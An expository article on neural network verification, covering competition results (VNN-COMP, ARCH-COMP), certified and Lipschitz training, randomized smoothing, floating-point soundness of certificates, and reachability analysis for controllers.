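Tools intended to be sound also gave wrong results. One benchmark consisted of 50 queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof was wrong. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its team had designed the benchmark.

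NeuralSAT and CORA nevertheless received points for those proofs in the official ranking. On CIFAR-100, NNV similarly received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. There were only 200 queries, so at least 19 of them earned points for both a proof and a counterexample. Some of NNV's claimed proofs may have come from its conformal method, which is only statistical.

Even when an algorithm is sound, programming errors and rounding can make the program unsound. An engineer can confirm a counterexample by running the network, but confirming a proof takes a second verifier or a record of the proof that another program can check. Kaulen and colleagues name such records as a long-term goal for the competition. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a wrong proof earns full points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

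### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first again. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. This was the tool's sixth win in a row, since Vorobyov and Ilyushin list it as the winner from 2021 to 2024.

The competition ranked thirteen tools. Vibecheck, which had not competed in 2025, came second, followed by PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA. The top eight all ran on a computer with a GPU. nnenum, the 2020 winner, ran without one and fell from sixth place to eleventh.

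The organisers also changed how they checked counterexamples. The input now had to satisfy the query's conditions exactly, while the output could miss a condition by up to 0.0001. A tool that found a counterexample relying on this tolerance still received full points, but the organisers didn't use the counterexample to penalise tools that had reported a proof. This prevents a rounding difference from counting against a correct proof, but a tool with a wrong proof can also avoid a penalty if the only counterexamples found rely on the tolerance.

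### Using more than one verifier

A competition's overall ranking doesn't show which tool would work best on a particular network. König and colleagues tested verifiers on local robustness queries in the maximum norm, using 79 networks, 38 for CIFAR pictures and 41 for MNIST digits. The tests took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. No single verifier was best on all the queries.

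König and colleagues assessed verifiers from a user's perspective. Users often run a tool with its standard settings, whereas competitors can tune theirs to the benchmarks in advance. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many queries that the other didn't. Most of the verifiers König and colleagues studied supported only ReLU networks, which limits the choice for anyone using other units.

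One suggestion is to run several verifiers in parallel and stop when one returns a result, or to train a model to predict which verifier suits a query. Stopping at the first result saves time, but if that result is a wrong proof, there is no second result to reveal the error. For a safety claim, it is better to let a second verifier finish and to investigate any disagreement between the two.

### How large the verified networks are

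The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN answered all 18 queries about it, with 17 proofs and one counterexample. Some queries allowed only one pixel to change, and others allowed all 150,528 pixel values to change. These results cover only a few small sets of pictures, not the network's behaviour on photographs in general.

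For other networks, verifiers covered much more of the input domain. The queries about controllers covered every state within stated limits, but the controller networks had at most six inputs and 4,000 parameters. The queries about aircraft parts varied between 2 and 16 sensor readings by 5% to 40%, and six of the seven tools answered all 62 queries.

Success with camera images often depends on a very small perturbation set. On a benchmark of indoor scenes, α,β-CROWN resolved 99 of 100 queries about networks with up to 7.4 million parameters, but the camera movements were tiny, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. On a traffic-sign benchmark with larger pixel changes, it found counterexamples for 43 of 45 queries and proved none.

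The sentence benchmark comes closest to language models, but the verified networks have only two layers. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which one of these networks then classifies. The proof covers a box of such lists but not the language model.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to verify larger networks by dividing the work between two GPUs. One method divides both the weights and the calculation. For a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units and more than a billion weights, it cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but that test only computed fast bounds, without splitting into cases. On a much smaller network with six layers of 256 units, the method loosened the bounds by more than 700 because it used interval arithmetic for some layers.

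Their other method divides only the stored weights and leaves the bounds unchanged. It reduced peak memory by 34–39% for wide networks when they computed fast bounds, but it saved no memory in branch and bound on the six-layer network. The weights there take up 1.5 megabytes, compared with about 1.5 gigabytes for the adjustable slopes for all the parts. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes among GPUs.

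Large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Those transformers had only two or three layers, and the queries let each pixel change by at most 1/255, yet the best tool left more than a third of the queries unanswered. Dividing the memory perfectly between two GPUs would at best double the size of network that fits, so current methods are far from being able to verify an entire large language model exactly.

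### Why parameter count is a poor measure

In the results table, some networks with 67 million parameters are easier to verify than others with 76,000. The larger networks have two inputs, and many of their weights are zero. Parameter count determines how much computation each bound takes, but the number of parts a verifier has to examine depends more on other things.

The difficulty of exact verification depends partly on how many units can switch within the region, since only those may need to be split into cases. A large network in which few units can switch may therefore be easier to verify than a small one in which most can. Enlarging the perturbation set usually lets more units switch, so the same network can be easy to verify at a small radius and impossible in practice at a larger one.

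The number of splits needed also depends on how close the claimed bound is to the true maximum. In the example, y ≤ 3 needs no split, because the straight-line bound already proves it. The true maximum is 2, and proving y ≤ 2 took two splits for the same network and region.

Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in difficulty. Suppose a unit's incoming sum z always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is always on and outputs z. One could replace it with

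2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z),

which also equals z but has two units that can switch. The ReluSplitter benchmark uses this general idea to turn existing networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. It starts from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and contains both original and altered networks, none with more than 625,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the queries, and the next best tool solved 35%.

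## Building networks that are easier to certify

An engineer who can't certify a network can train a new one to be easier to certify, instead of waiting for a better verifier. The new network will usually make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. How many more depends on the training method and the size of the perturbation set.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training reduces the loss at each training input. Robust training aims to reduce the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set around that input. Computing that loss exactly is as hard as exact verification, and training would need it millions of times, so practical methods use a substitute. An attack such as PGD finds a lower bound on the highest loss, and a bounding method finds an upper bound.

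Suppose a classifier has two categories, and the correct one leads by 2 at a training picture. The cross-entropy, a common loss, is log(1 + exp(−lead)), which is 0.13 here. PGD finds an altered picture where the lead is only 1 and the loss is 0.31. Interval arithmetic proves that the lead never falls below −0.5 in the perturbation set, so the loss never exceeds 0.97. The worst-case loss therefore lies between 0.31 and 0.97.

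Adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce a lower bound on the worst-case cross-entropy loss, and certified training adjusts them to reduce an upper bound. If certified training brings the upper bound below log 2 (about 0.69), the correct class scores highest throughout the set of allowed inputs, so the bound itself certifies the network's classification of the image.

### Adversarial training gives no proof

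Adversarial training alters each training input to try to make the network err, then updates the weights using the altered input. This makes networks much harder to attack but does little to help a verifier. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 photographs, using networks of the same design and measuring changes to the input in the maximum norm. The verifier checked the first 500 test pictures, with up to 600 seconds for each.

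| Radius | Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The adversarially trained networks may be more robust, since they did better under attack at both radii. But the verifier could prove almost nothing about them, so a safety argument would have to rely on the attacks having been strong enough.

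Adversarial training is also slow, because ten steps of PGD take ten extra gradient calculations for every update. A single-step attack is faster, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to resist that one attack and still fails against stronger ones. In the doctoral thesis *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, Durand (2025) reports that adding certified training prevented this in some experimental settings. Bounds can therefore be useful in training even if nobody plans to verify the network.

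### Why loose bounds train well

Interval arithmetic, the loosest bounding method in common use, has usually worked best for training, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as central to all recent leading methods.

For training, it is convenient to describe each interval by its centre μ and half-width r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

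Wμ + b and |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. A ReLU is then applied to the two ends of each interval. The half-width depends directly on the sizes of the weights, so training can narrow the intervals by shrinking the weights that widen them most.

De Palma attributes the success of loose bounds to their relative smoothness and continuity. The earlier two-unit network, y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂), shows how a tighter method can produce a bound that jumps. Suppose the method bounds each ReLU from below with a line, using slope 1 if the ReLU's input range extends further above zero than below it and slope 0 otherwise. If both units have a bias of −0.01, their input ranges run from −2.01 to 1.99, so both slopes are 0 and the lower bound on y is 0. If the biases rise to 0.01, both slopes jump to 1 and the bound drops to −1.98, while the interval bound stays at 0. Gradient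 descent follows gradual changes, so a jump like this can mislead it.

The looseness of interval bounds also matters less when the network is trained with them, because training changes the network until they are fairly tight. But this restricts the functions the network can represent. De Palma cites research showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and tries to make such training easier.

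Training on interval bounds from the start tends to be unstable, so practitioners usually begin with the ordinary loss and a very small perturbation set. They then enlarge the set and give the bounds more weight over many passes through the data.

### Mixtures of attack and bound

Networks trained only on interval bounds are easy to verify but relatively inaccurate. Newer methods combine the bound with an attack. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. In the example, giving the bound a weight of 0.1 produces a loss of 0.38. CC-IBP averages the leads before computing the loss, which gives a lead of 0.85 and a loss of 0.36. SABR uses PGD to find a damaging input and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it.

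None of these losses is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true worst-case loss. The proof is still valid, because it comes from a verifier that examines the finished network. But networks trained with these losses usually need a verifier that splits the problem into cases, whereas simple interval bounds can be enough for a network trained on those bounds alone.

De Palma improved the mixtures by also training each network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, this raised CC-IBP's average accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and its certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. With a radius of 8/255, accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but certified accuracy stayed at about 35%.

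Comparisons between these methods are less reliable than the precision of the published figures suggests. Each method has settings that trade accuracy for certifiability, and most papers report only one combination. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for all the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and certifiability. They found that earlier researchers had often chosen the settings poorly. With better settings, CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, gained nearly 6% in accuracy over its best published results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, the older methods were still among the best, and the researchers conclude that progress there has stalled.

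They also followed the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test set, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using pictures held back from training instead. The results were worse for every method. Published certified accuracies for this family of methods therefore probably overestimate certified accuracy on new pictures, even when every proof is correct.

Verification also takes a long time. For the SABR networks at 2/255, it took 1,585 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours without changing which trade-offs came out best.

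### Layers that cannot enlarge a change

A designer can also limit a network's Lipschitz constant from the start, instead of training the network to have tight bounds. If no layer can enlarge a change in its input, the whole network can't either, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The product of the layers' norms is then a useful bound on that constant, whereas for an ordinary network it can be thousands of times too high.

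Dividing each weight matrix by its norm prevents it from amplifying changes in its input, but can also erase information. Suppose a layer doubles changes in one direction and halves them in another. After division by 2, the factors are 1 and 0.25. Ten such layers with their directions aligned would shrink changes in the second direction to about a millionth of their size.

Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, as rotations do. For two inputs, a rotation depends only on its angle, so training can change the angle freely and the layer will still be a rotation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes similar formulas that turn any square matrix of free parameters into an orthogonal one. Other methods add a penalty to the loss when a matrix is not orthogonal, but this only makes the matrix approximately orthogonal,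 so it doesn't strictly limit the Lipschitz constant.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with orthogonal matrices and trains them in steps that keep them orthogonal, apart from small numerical errors that it corrects regularly. This takes little enough computation to work for networks with one to two billion parameters. To combine neighbouring parts of a picture, the network shifts some of its internal values sideways or up and down, which also preserves lengths.

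The choice of nonlinear unit also matters. A ReLU never enlarges a change in its input, but it erases any change from one negative input to another. One alternative is to sort values in pairs, so that (3, 5) becomes (5, 3). LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some values and leaves the rest unchanged.

The steepness of transformers, the design behind most language models, is harder to limit. Their attention layers multiply values derived from the input by one another, so the output's slope can grow without limit as the input grows, as the slope of x² does. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of image networks built from more conventional layers.

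### Reading the certificate from the scores

The scores of a 1-Lipschitz network can't move farther than its input, so the certificate takes one subtraction and one division. Suppose distances are Euclidean and the top score exceeds the next by 0.5. The smallest change that closes this gap lowers the top score by 0.25 and raises the other by 0.25, which moves the list of scores by √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. No change of the input smaller than 0.35 can therefore alter the label.

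In general, if the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L,

radius = (top score − next score) / (L√2).

Dividing the gap by √2 is valid only if the list of scores as a whole has this constant. If the constant holds only for each score separately, the divisor is 2. The divisor is also 2 when both distances use the maximum norm, so a gap of 0.5 then certifies a radius of 0.25.

Calculating the certificate takes a single run of the network, so a deployed system can do it for every input. A verifier that takes minutes per image can only check a sample of images before deployment.

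A large gap means little unless the Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues give the example of an ordinary ResNet-56 classifier, whose gap at one CIFAR-10 picture was 10.2 but vanished within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius around the same picture was about 0.24.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure that the correct score leads the others by much, so the training loss has to reward large leads. Certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a lead of at least 0.71, and a suitable loss penalises any smaller lead. Designers can also adjust how strongly training rewards accuracy relative to large leads. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) does this for networks that assign a category to every pixel.

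The program that calculates the radius can still contain errors. Brau and colleagues cite a study that found exploitable flaws in the reference program for GloRo, a well-known method of this kind. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, but an attack found more adversarial examples within that radius than would be possible if the certificates were all correct. Some programs also estimate a layer's norm by a method that approaches the true value from below. If they stop early, the estimate is too small and the certified radius is too large.

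### Lipschitz and monotone networks for regression

For regression, such a design limits the network's slope, which the earlier error bound for the wavy function lacked. With 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the function added at most 0.017 to that bound. If the designer limits the network's slope to 34, the same as the function's, the network adds at most another 0.017. The error anywhere is then at most 0.034 above the largest error at a sample.

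Restricting a network to be 1-Lipschitz need not reduce its accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite proofs that suitable 1-Lipschitz designs can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function as closely as desired on a bounded region. Multiplying the output by 34 extends this to functions with slopes up to 34.

Sometimes an engineer knows only that a quantity never falls when an input rises. A network with ReLU units, non-negative weights and biases of any sign always has this property, because every step preserves order. Its exact range over a box of inputs can then be found in two runs, one with every input at its lowest value and one with every input at its highest.

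Monotonicity can limit the error without a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a car brakes at a constant 5 metres per second squared, so its braking distance is 40 metres from 20 metres per second and 48.4 metres from 22. If a monotone network is exact at both speeds, its output and the true distance both lie between 40 and 48.4 metres at every speed in between. The error is therefore at most 8.4 metres, and if the network is also exact at an additional sample at 21 metres per second, the limit falls to 4.3 metres. With several inputs, bounding the error at a point requires one sample that is no higher than the point in any input and another that is no lower in any. Such pairs become rare as the number of inputs grows.

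If all the weights are non-negative and all the units are ReLUs, the network's function can only curve upwards. It could not fit the speed of sound, for example, which rises more slowly as the temperature increases. Adding units that compute min(0, t) allows the function to curve downwards as well.

Another solution is to add the input x₁ to the output of a 1-Lipschitz network g. The sum g(x) + x₁ never falls when x₁ rises alone, because g can fall by no more than x₁ has risen. The designer can exempt the other inputs from this requirement, which is useful if the output should rise with speed but may rise or fall with temperature.

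### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier of any size or design without looking at its weights. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the standard certificate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They start from an ordinary base classifier f and define a new, smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the category that f(x + noise) returns most often.

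The noise is an independent normal random number for each input value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the leading category has a probability of at least p under this noise, and p is above one half, g returns the same category for every input within the Euclidean distance

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.84, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so the radius is about σ.

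To see why, suppose x moves in some direction. The base classifier returns the leading category, A, for a share p of the noisy copies. The move reduces that share the most if all the copies labelled A lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For a share p to lie on that side, the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. Until x reaches it, more than half of the noisy copies still receive the label A. The full proof shows that A cannot lose its majority sooner under any other arrangement with the same p.

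Brau and colleagues derive the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance that x moves. The class loses its majority when p falls to one half, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero, so x must move at least σ × Φ⁻¹(p) before that happens.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. A small first sample identifies the leading category, and a separate large one provides a lower bound on its probability. Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 copies in the second sample receive the same label. The lower bound at 99.9% confidence is the value of p for which p^100,000 = 0.001, which is 0.99993. This is the same calculation as for random tests that find no failure. The inverse normal of 0.99993 is about 3.81, and multiplying by σ gives a radius of about 1.9.

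This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at this σ and confidence. A million copies, all in agreement, would increase it only to about 2.2. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agreed, the certified radius would be about 1.1.

### What the smoothing certificate covers

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g. An engineer who certifies g but installs the faster f has no guarantee, and f may have an adversarial example very close to the input. Even without a certificate, g needs many runs of f to find the most frequent label. Fully certifying every picture from a camera that delivers ten a second, with 100,000 copies of each, would take a million runs a second.

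Hu and colleagues consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical use because it takes so much computation and because a certificate can be wrong. The second objection seems weaker, since in the example, raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% with the same number of copies would reduce the radius only from 1.91 to 1.82. The computation is harder to avoid, and Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations cover no more than 1,000 test pictures.

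The noise also limits accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognise objects through it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it a distance of about 28, far more than the certified radius of 1.9. For a given share of agreeing copies, the radius grows in proportion to σ, but a larger σ also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers that share. Some researchers first remove much of the noise with a diffusion model, a network of the kind used to generate pictures.

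For changes measured in the maximum norm, the certificate weakens as the number of input values grows. If each of d values changes by ε, the Euclidean distance is ε√d. A Euclidean radius of 1.9 therefore covers all changes up to 0.034 per value in a CIFAR-10 picture, or between eight and nine of the 255 brightness steps. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same radius covers all changes only up to 0.005 per value, or little more than one step.

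### Certified accuracy in 2026

The best recent results depend strongly on the norm and radius. De Palma's figures in this table are averages over six training runs that used the mixed loss and imitation. Hu and colleagues' figures come from LipNeXt. The rows marked "extra data" are for a larger network also trained on generated images.

| Pictures | Source | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
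|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | De Palma | maximum, 2/255 | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | De Palma | maximum, 8/255 | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | Euclidean, 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | Euclidean, 108/255 | 85.0% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, extra data | Hu and colleagues | Euclidean, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, extra data | Hu and colleagues | Euclidean, 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
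| ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | De Palma | maximum, 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues | Euclidean, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues | Euclidean, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

An ordinarily trained network reaches a clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered pictures) of about 95% on CIFAR-10. The largest LipNeXt network comes close to this, but the networks with certificates in the maximum norm do not.

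Results in different norms are hard to compare. On CIFAR-10, a maximum-norm limit of 2/255 allows every value to change by that amount, which moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 0.43. This is well beyond a Euclidean limit of 36/255, or 0.14. But the Euclidean limit allows a single value to change by 36/255, which the maximum-norm limit excludes. A proof for either limit therefore doesn't cover the other.

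The radii are also small compared with the changes that occur in ordinary camera use. Brightening every value of a full-size ImageNet picture by 1/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.5, which is more than even the certificate with radius 1 covers.

Smoothing has achieved much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported 71% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, using a diffusion model to remove noise. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 41.2% at less than a third of that radius. But its certificate doesn't depend on random sampling and takes one run of the network instead of many thousands.

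### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

For some problems, a network could in principle have both perfect accuracy and certified robustness. Suppose two categories are always at least 2ε apart. Let a(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input in the first category and b(x) the distance to the nearest in the second. The score

(b(x) − a(x)) / 2

is 1-Lipschitz. It is at least ε throughout the first category and at most −ε throughout the second, so its sign classifies every input correctly and robustly within any radius below ε. People can usually still recognise a photograph after changes of 8/255 per pixel, which suggests that most photographs with different correct labels are far enough apart.

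This score requires knowing every possible input in both categories, but a training set contains only some of them. A network can therefore only learn an approximation from the available data, which may not be good enough. Brau and colleagues cite an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. If that trend continues, each further gain of the same size will require doubling the training set again.

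Even robustness without a proof seems to require a lot of computation. According to a forecast that Brau and colleagues cite, raising robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74% to a plateau of about 90% would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations in training, compared with more than 10^21 for the existing network. The forecast extrapolates from current training methods, so a better method could change it.

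There is good evidence that present methods are somewhat less accurate than they could be. Better settings alone improved CROWN-IBP by nearly 6%, and training networks to imitate an adversarially trained one improved several other methods. Larger networks also help, as Bubeck and Sellke's law suggests. When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, with about 16 times as many parameters, its clean accuracy on 400 ImageNet categories rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and its certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%.

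On CIFAR-10, enlarging a network improves accuracy less at larger radii. When Hu and colleagues doubled the parameters of the network trained with generated pictures, clean accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points. Certified accuracy rose by 2.5 points at 36/255, but by less than one point at 72/255 and 108/255. Without the generated pictures, a larger network had lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii because it overfitted the training set.

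The picture is similar in the maximum norm. At 2/255, better training still brings gains, which suggests that current methods cause part of the loss. At 8/255, several methods reach about the same certified accuracy. De Palma suspects that this reflects a fundamental limit of ReLU networks rather than of the task, since Lipschitz designs do better on that benchmark, but nobody has proved it. De Palma's best network at that radius mislabels about 45% of the unaltered test pictures.

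## From a verified network to a working system

A certificate describes a mathematical function, but the machine runs a program that only approximates that function. The program's inputs come from sensors, and its outputs change what the sensors measure next. Each of these can make a correct proof useless for the machine.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, so 1,000 + 4 − 1,000 gives 0, whereas 1,000 − 1,000 + 4 gives 4. A network's layers can add up hundreds of products, and different programs and processors add them in different orders.

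Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether rounding could invalidate a verifier's guarantees. They applied MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programs, to two small networks, one for MNIST digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. For 32 pictures from each dataset, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier could only just prove robustness. They then searched for counterexamples in five implementations of each network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a picture in the perturbation set that received a different label, even though the verifier had ruled this out. One implementation, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

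CROWN, which computes looser bounds, could not prove robustness for any of the adjusted digits, so it gave no wrong results for them. It did produce false guarantees for a network that Jia and Rinard had built to cause such errors.

Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that this is not enough to guarantee how a deployed network behaves. A verifier is theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed network can produce, given the precision and order of operations used in deployment. Even a verifier that calculates exactly is only theoretically sound if the deployed network rounds.

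Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers in ten settings on digit-recognition networks with hidden behaviour that only certain kinds of arithmetic trigger. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another was 0.11% accurate when a GPU processed the pictures one at a time and 98.11% accurate when the same GPU processed them in batches of ten. None of the verifiers detected the behaviour that depended on precision. Three networks had behaviour that depended on the order of addition, and every verifier detected it in the easiest of these but missed it in the hardest. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight deployments tested, but a practically sound verifier would have to allow for every order that could occur.

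Networks that nobody has tampered with seem much less vulnerable. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions. For three image networks, a search found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, and none for ordinary test pictures at the usual radii.

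Murray then changed the networks' weights so that rounding errors grew enormously, while the functions they would compute without rounding stayed almost the same. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures, but at least 24 of these certificates were false. For the CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were false. Rounding is therefore probably a minor risk for engineers who train their own network, but a serious one for those who accept a network from a supplier they don't trust.

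### Ways to allow for rounding

A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is then practically sound if it follows the deployed network's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rule. But many systems have no fixed order, and *TAO* (2025) notes that making their results repeatable slows them down and takes engineering effort. Moving the network to a lower-precision chip or switching to a faster method of calculation can also invalidate the proof.

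Murray bounds the effect of rounding separately. A rounded network has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The method therefore keeps the constant L of the exact network and requires

lead > L × ε + rounding allowance.

The allowance is an upper bound on how far the rounded outputs can differ from the exact ones anywhere in the perturbation set. If L × ε is 0.40 and the allowance is 0.02, a lead of 0.41 passes the exact check but fails the one that includes the allowance.

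The check takes milliseconds per input, and it lost few certificates on most of the networks tested. It lost more on CIFAR-10, but measurements in higher precision before deployment recovered most of them. The existing verifier Murray compared it with lost more than half of its certificates on most of the networks when it allowed for rounding in 32-bit arithmetic.

Another option is to restrict the numbers in the network so that rounding errors can be removed. Suppose every weight is a multiple of 1/8 and every incoming value a multiple of 1/16. The exact sum is then a multiple of 1/128. If the accumulated error is below 1/256, rounding the sum to the nearest multiple of 1/128 restores the exact value, whatever the order of addition. Networks restricted in this way are called quantised. Sound and complete verifiers exist for the most extreme kind, binarised networks, but Jia and Rinard noted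 in 2020 that researchers had done much less work on training quantised networks to be robust.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A programming error can also make a verifier report a false proof, as happened in the 2025 verification competition. To guard against this, the verifier can write out its proof for a smaller program to check. For the earlier claim that h₁ + h₂ is at most 2, the written proof would list the three cases and the inequalities that settle each one. When both units are on, the output is 2x₁, so the checker only has to double the inequality x₁ ≤ 1. Checking a proof is much easier than finding it, but the proof grows with the number of cases, and a hard query can have millions.

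Murray used Rocq, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to verify the theory behind the rounding allowance. A separate Python program issues the certificates, and it has no such proof.

A checked proof also covers only what its theorem states. The certifier that Murray refuted had a formal proof, but its theorem assumed that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

### From pixels to scenes

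Even a proof that accounts for every rounding error starts from the numbers the sensor delivers. A proof about a set of images covers a real scene only if the camera's image of that scene is in the set. As noted earlier, a set that allows only small changes to each pixel excludes the effects of most ordinary camera movement.

Engineers can instead put a model of the camera in front of the network, as in the earlier examples of brightness and fog, so that the claim covers a range of distances or camera angles. But pixels change abruptly where one object hides another, which makes bounds over a range of positions loose.

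The model can also be a generative network that turns a few quantities, such as an aircraft's position on a runway, into a picture. A verifier can check this network and the controller together as one larger network. But the proof covers only pictures that the generative network can produce, and if its training pictures contained no skid marks, it may never produce any. As with the fog model, someone has to compare the pictures with real ones.

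The proof can also leave out the pictures. The engineer assumes, for example, that the camera system reports distances to within one metre, and proves that the controller is safe for every reading within that error. That assumption then needs its own evidence, which usually comes from tests and has the statistical limits described earlier.

### When outputs change the next inputs

A controller's errors can add up because each output affects the next input. If a car's heading is off by half a degree at 20 metres per second, the car drifts 17 centimetres sideways every second. Its camera soon shows the road from a position that may be rare in the training data, and the network may make larger errors there.

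Reachability analysis follows this loop for all starting states at once:

1. Choose a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Bound the network's output over that set.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the system could reach before the next decision.
4. Check whether this set overlaps the unsafe states, then repeat from step 2 with the new set.

The sets are usually larger than necessary, and the excess can grow at each step. Suppose a car is at most 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and at each step the network moves it back by half its current distance. After ten steps it is within a millimetre of the centre. Interval arithmetic bounds the position between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the two as if they were unrelated. After one step the range is −1.5 to 1.5, and after ten it extends 58 metres to each side.

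Better methods track how the correction depends on the position. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with polynomials that describe the motion. Splitting the starting set into smaller parts also helps. But each step still adds some error, and the next step begins with the enlarged set.

### The 2026 ARCH competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that analyse such loops, and it deliberately does not rank the tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several instances with different controllers or starting conditions, and not every tool was run on all of them.

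| Tool | Instances reported | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

One of immrax's two refutations is doubtful, because the accompanying text describes the same benchmark as verified.

All four tools proved that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front slows down. Each proof took less than four seconds to compute. Three tools showed that a vertical collision-avoidance system is unsafe for two of four initial rates of descent, even when the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations.

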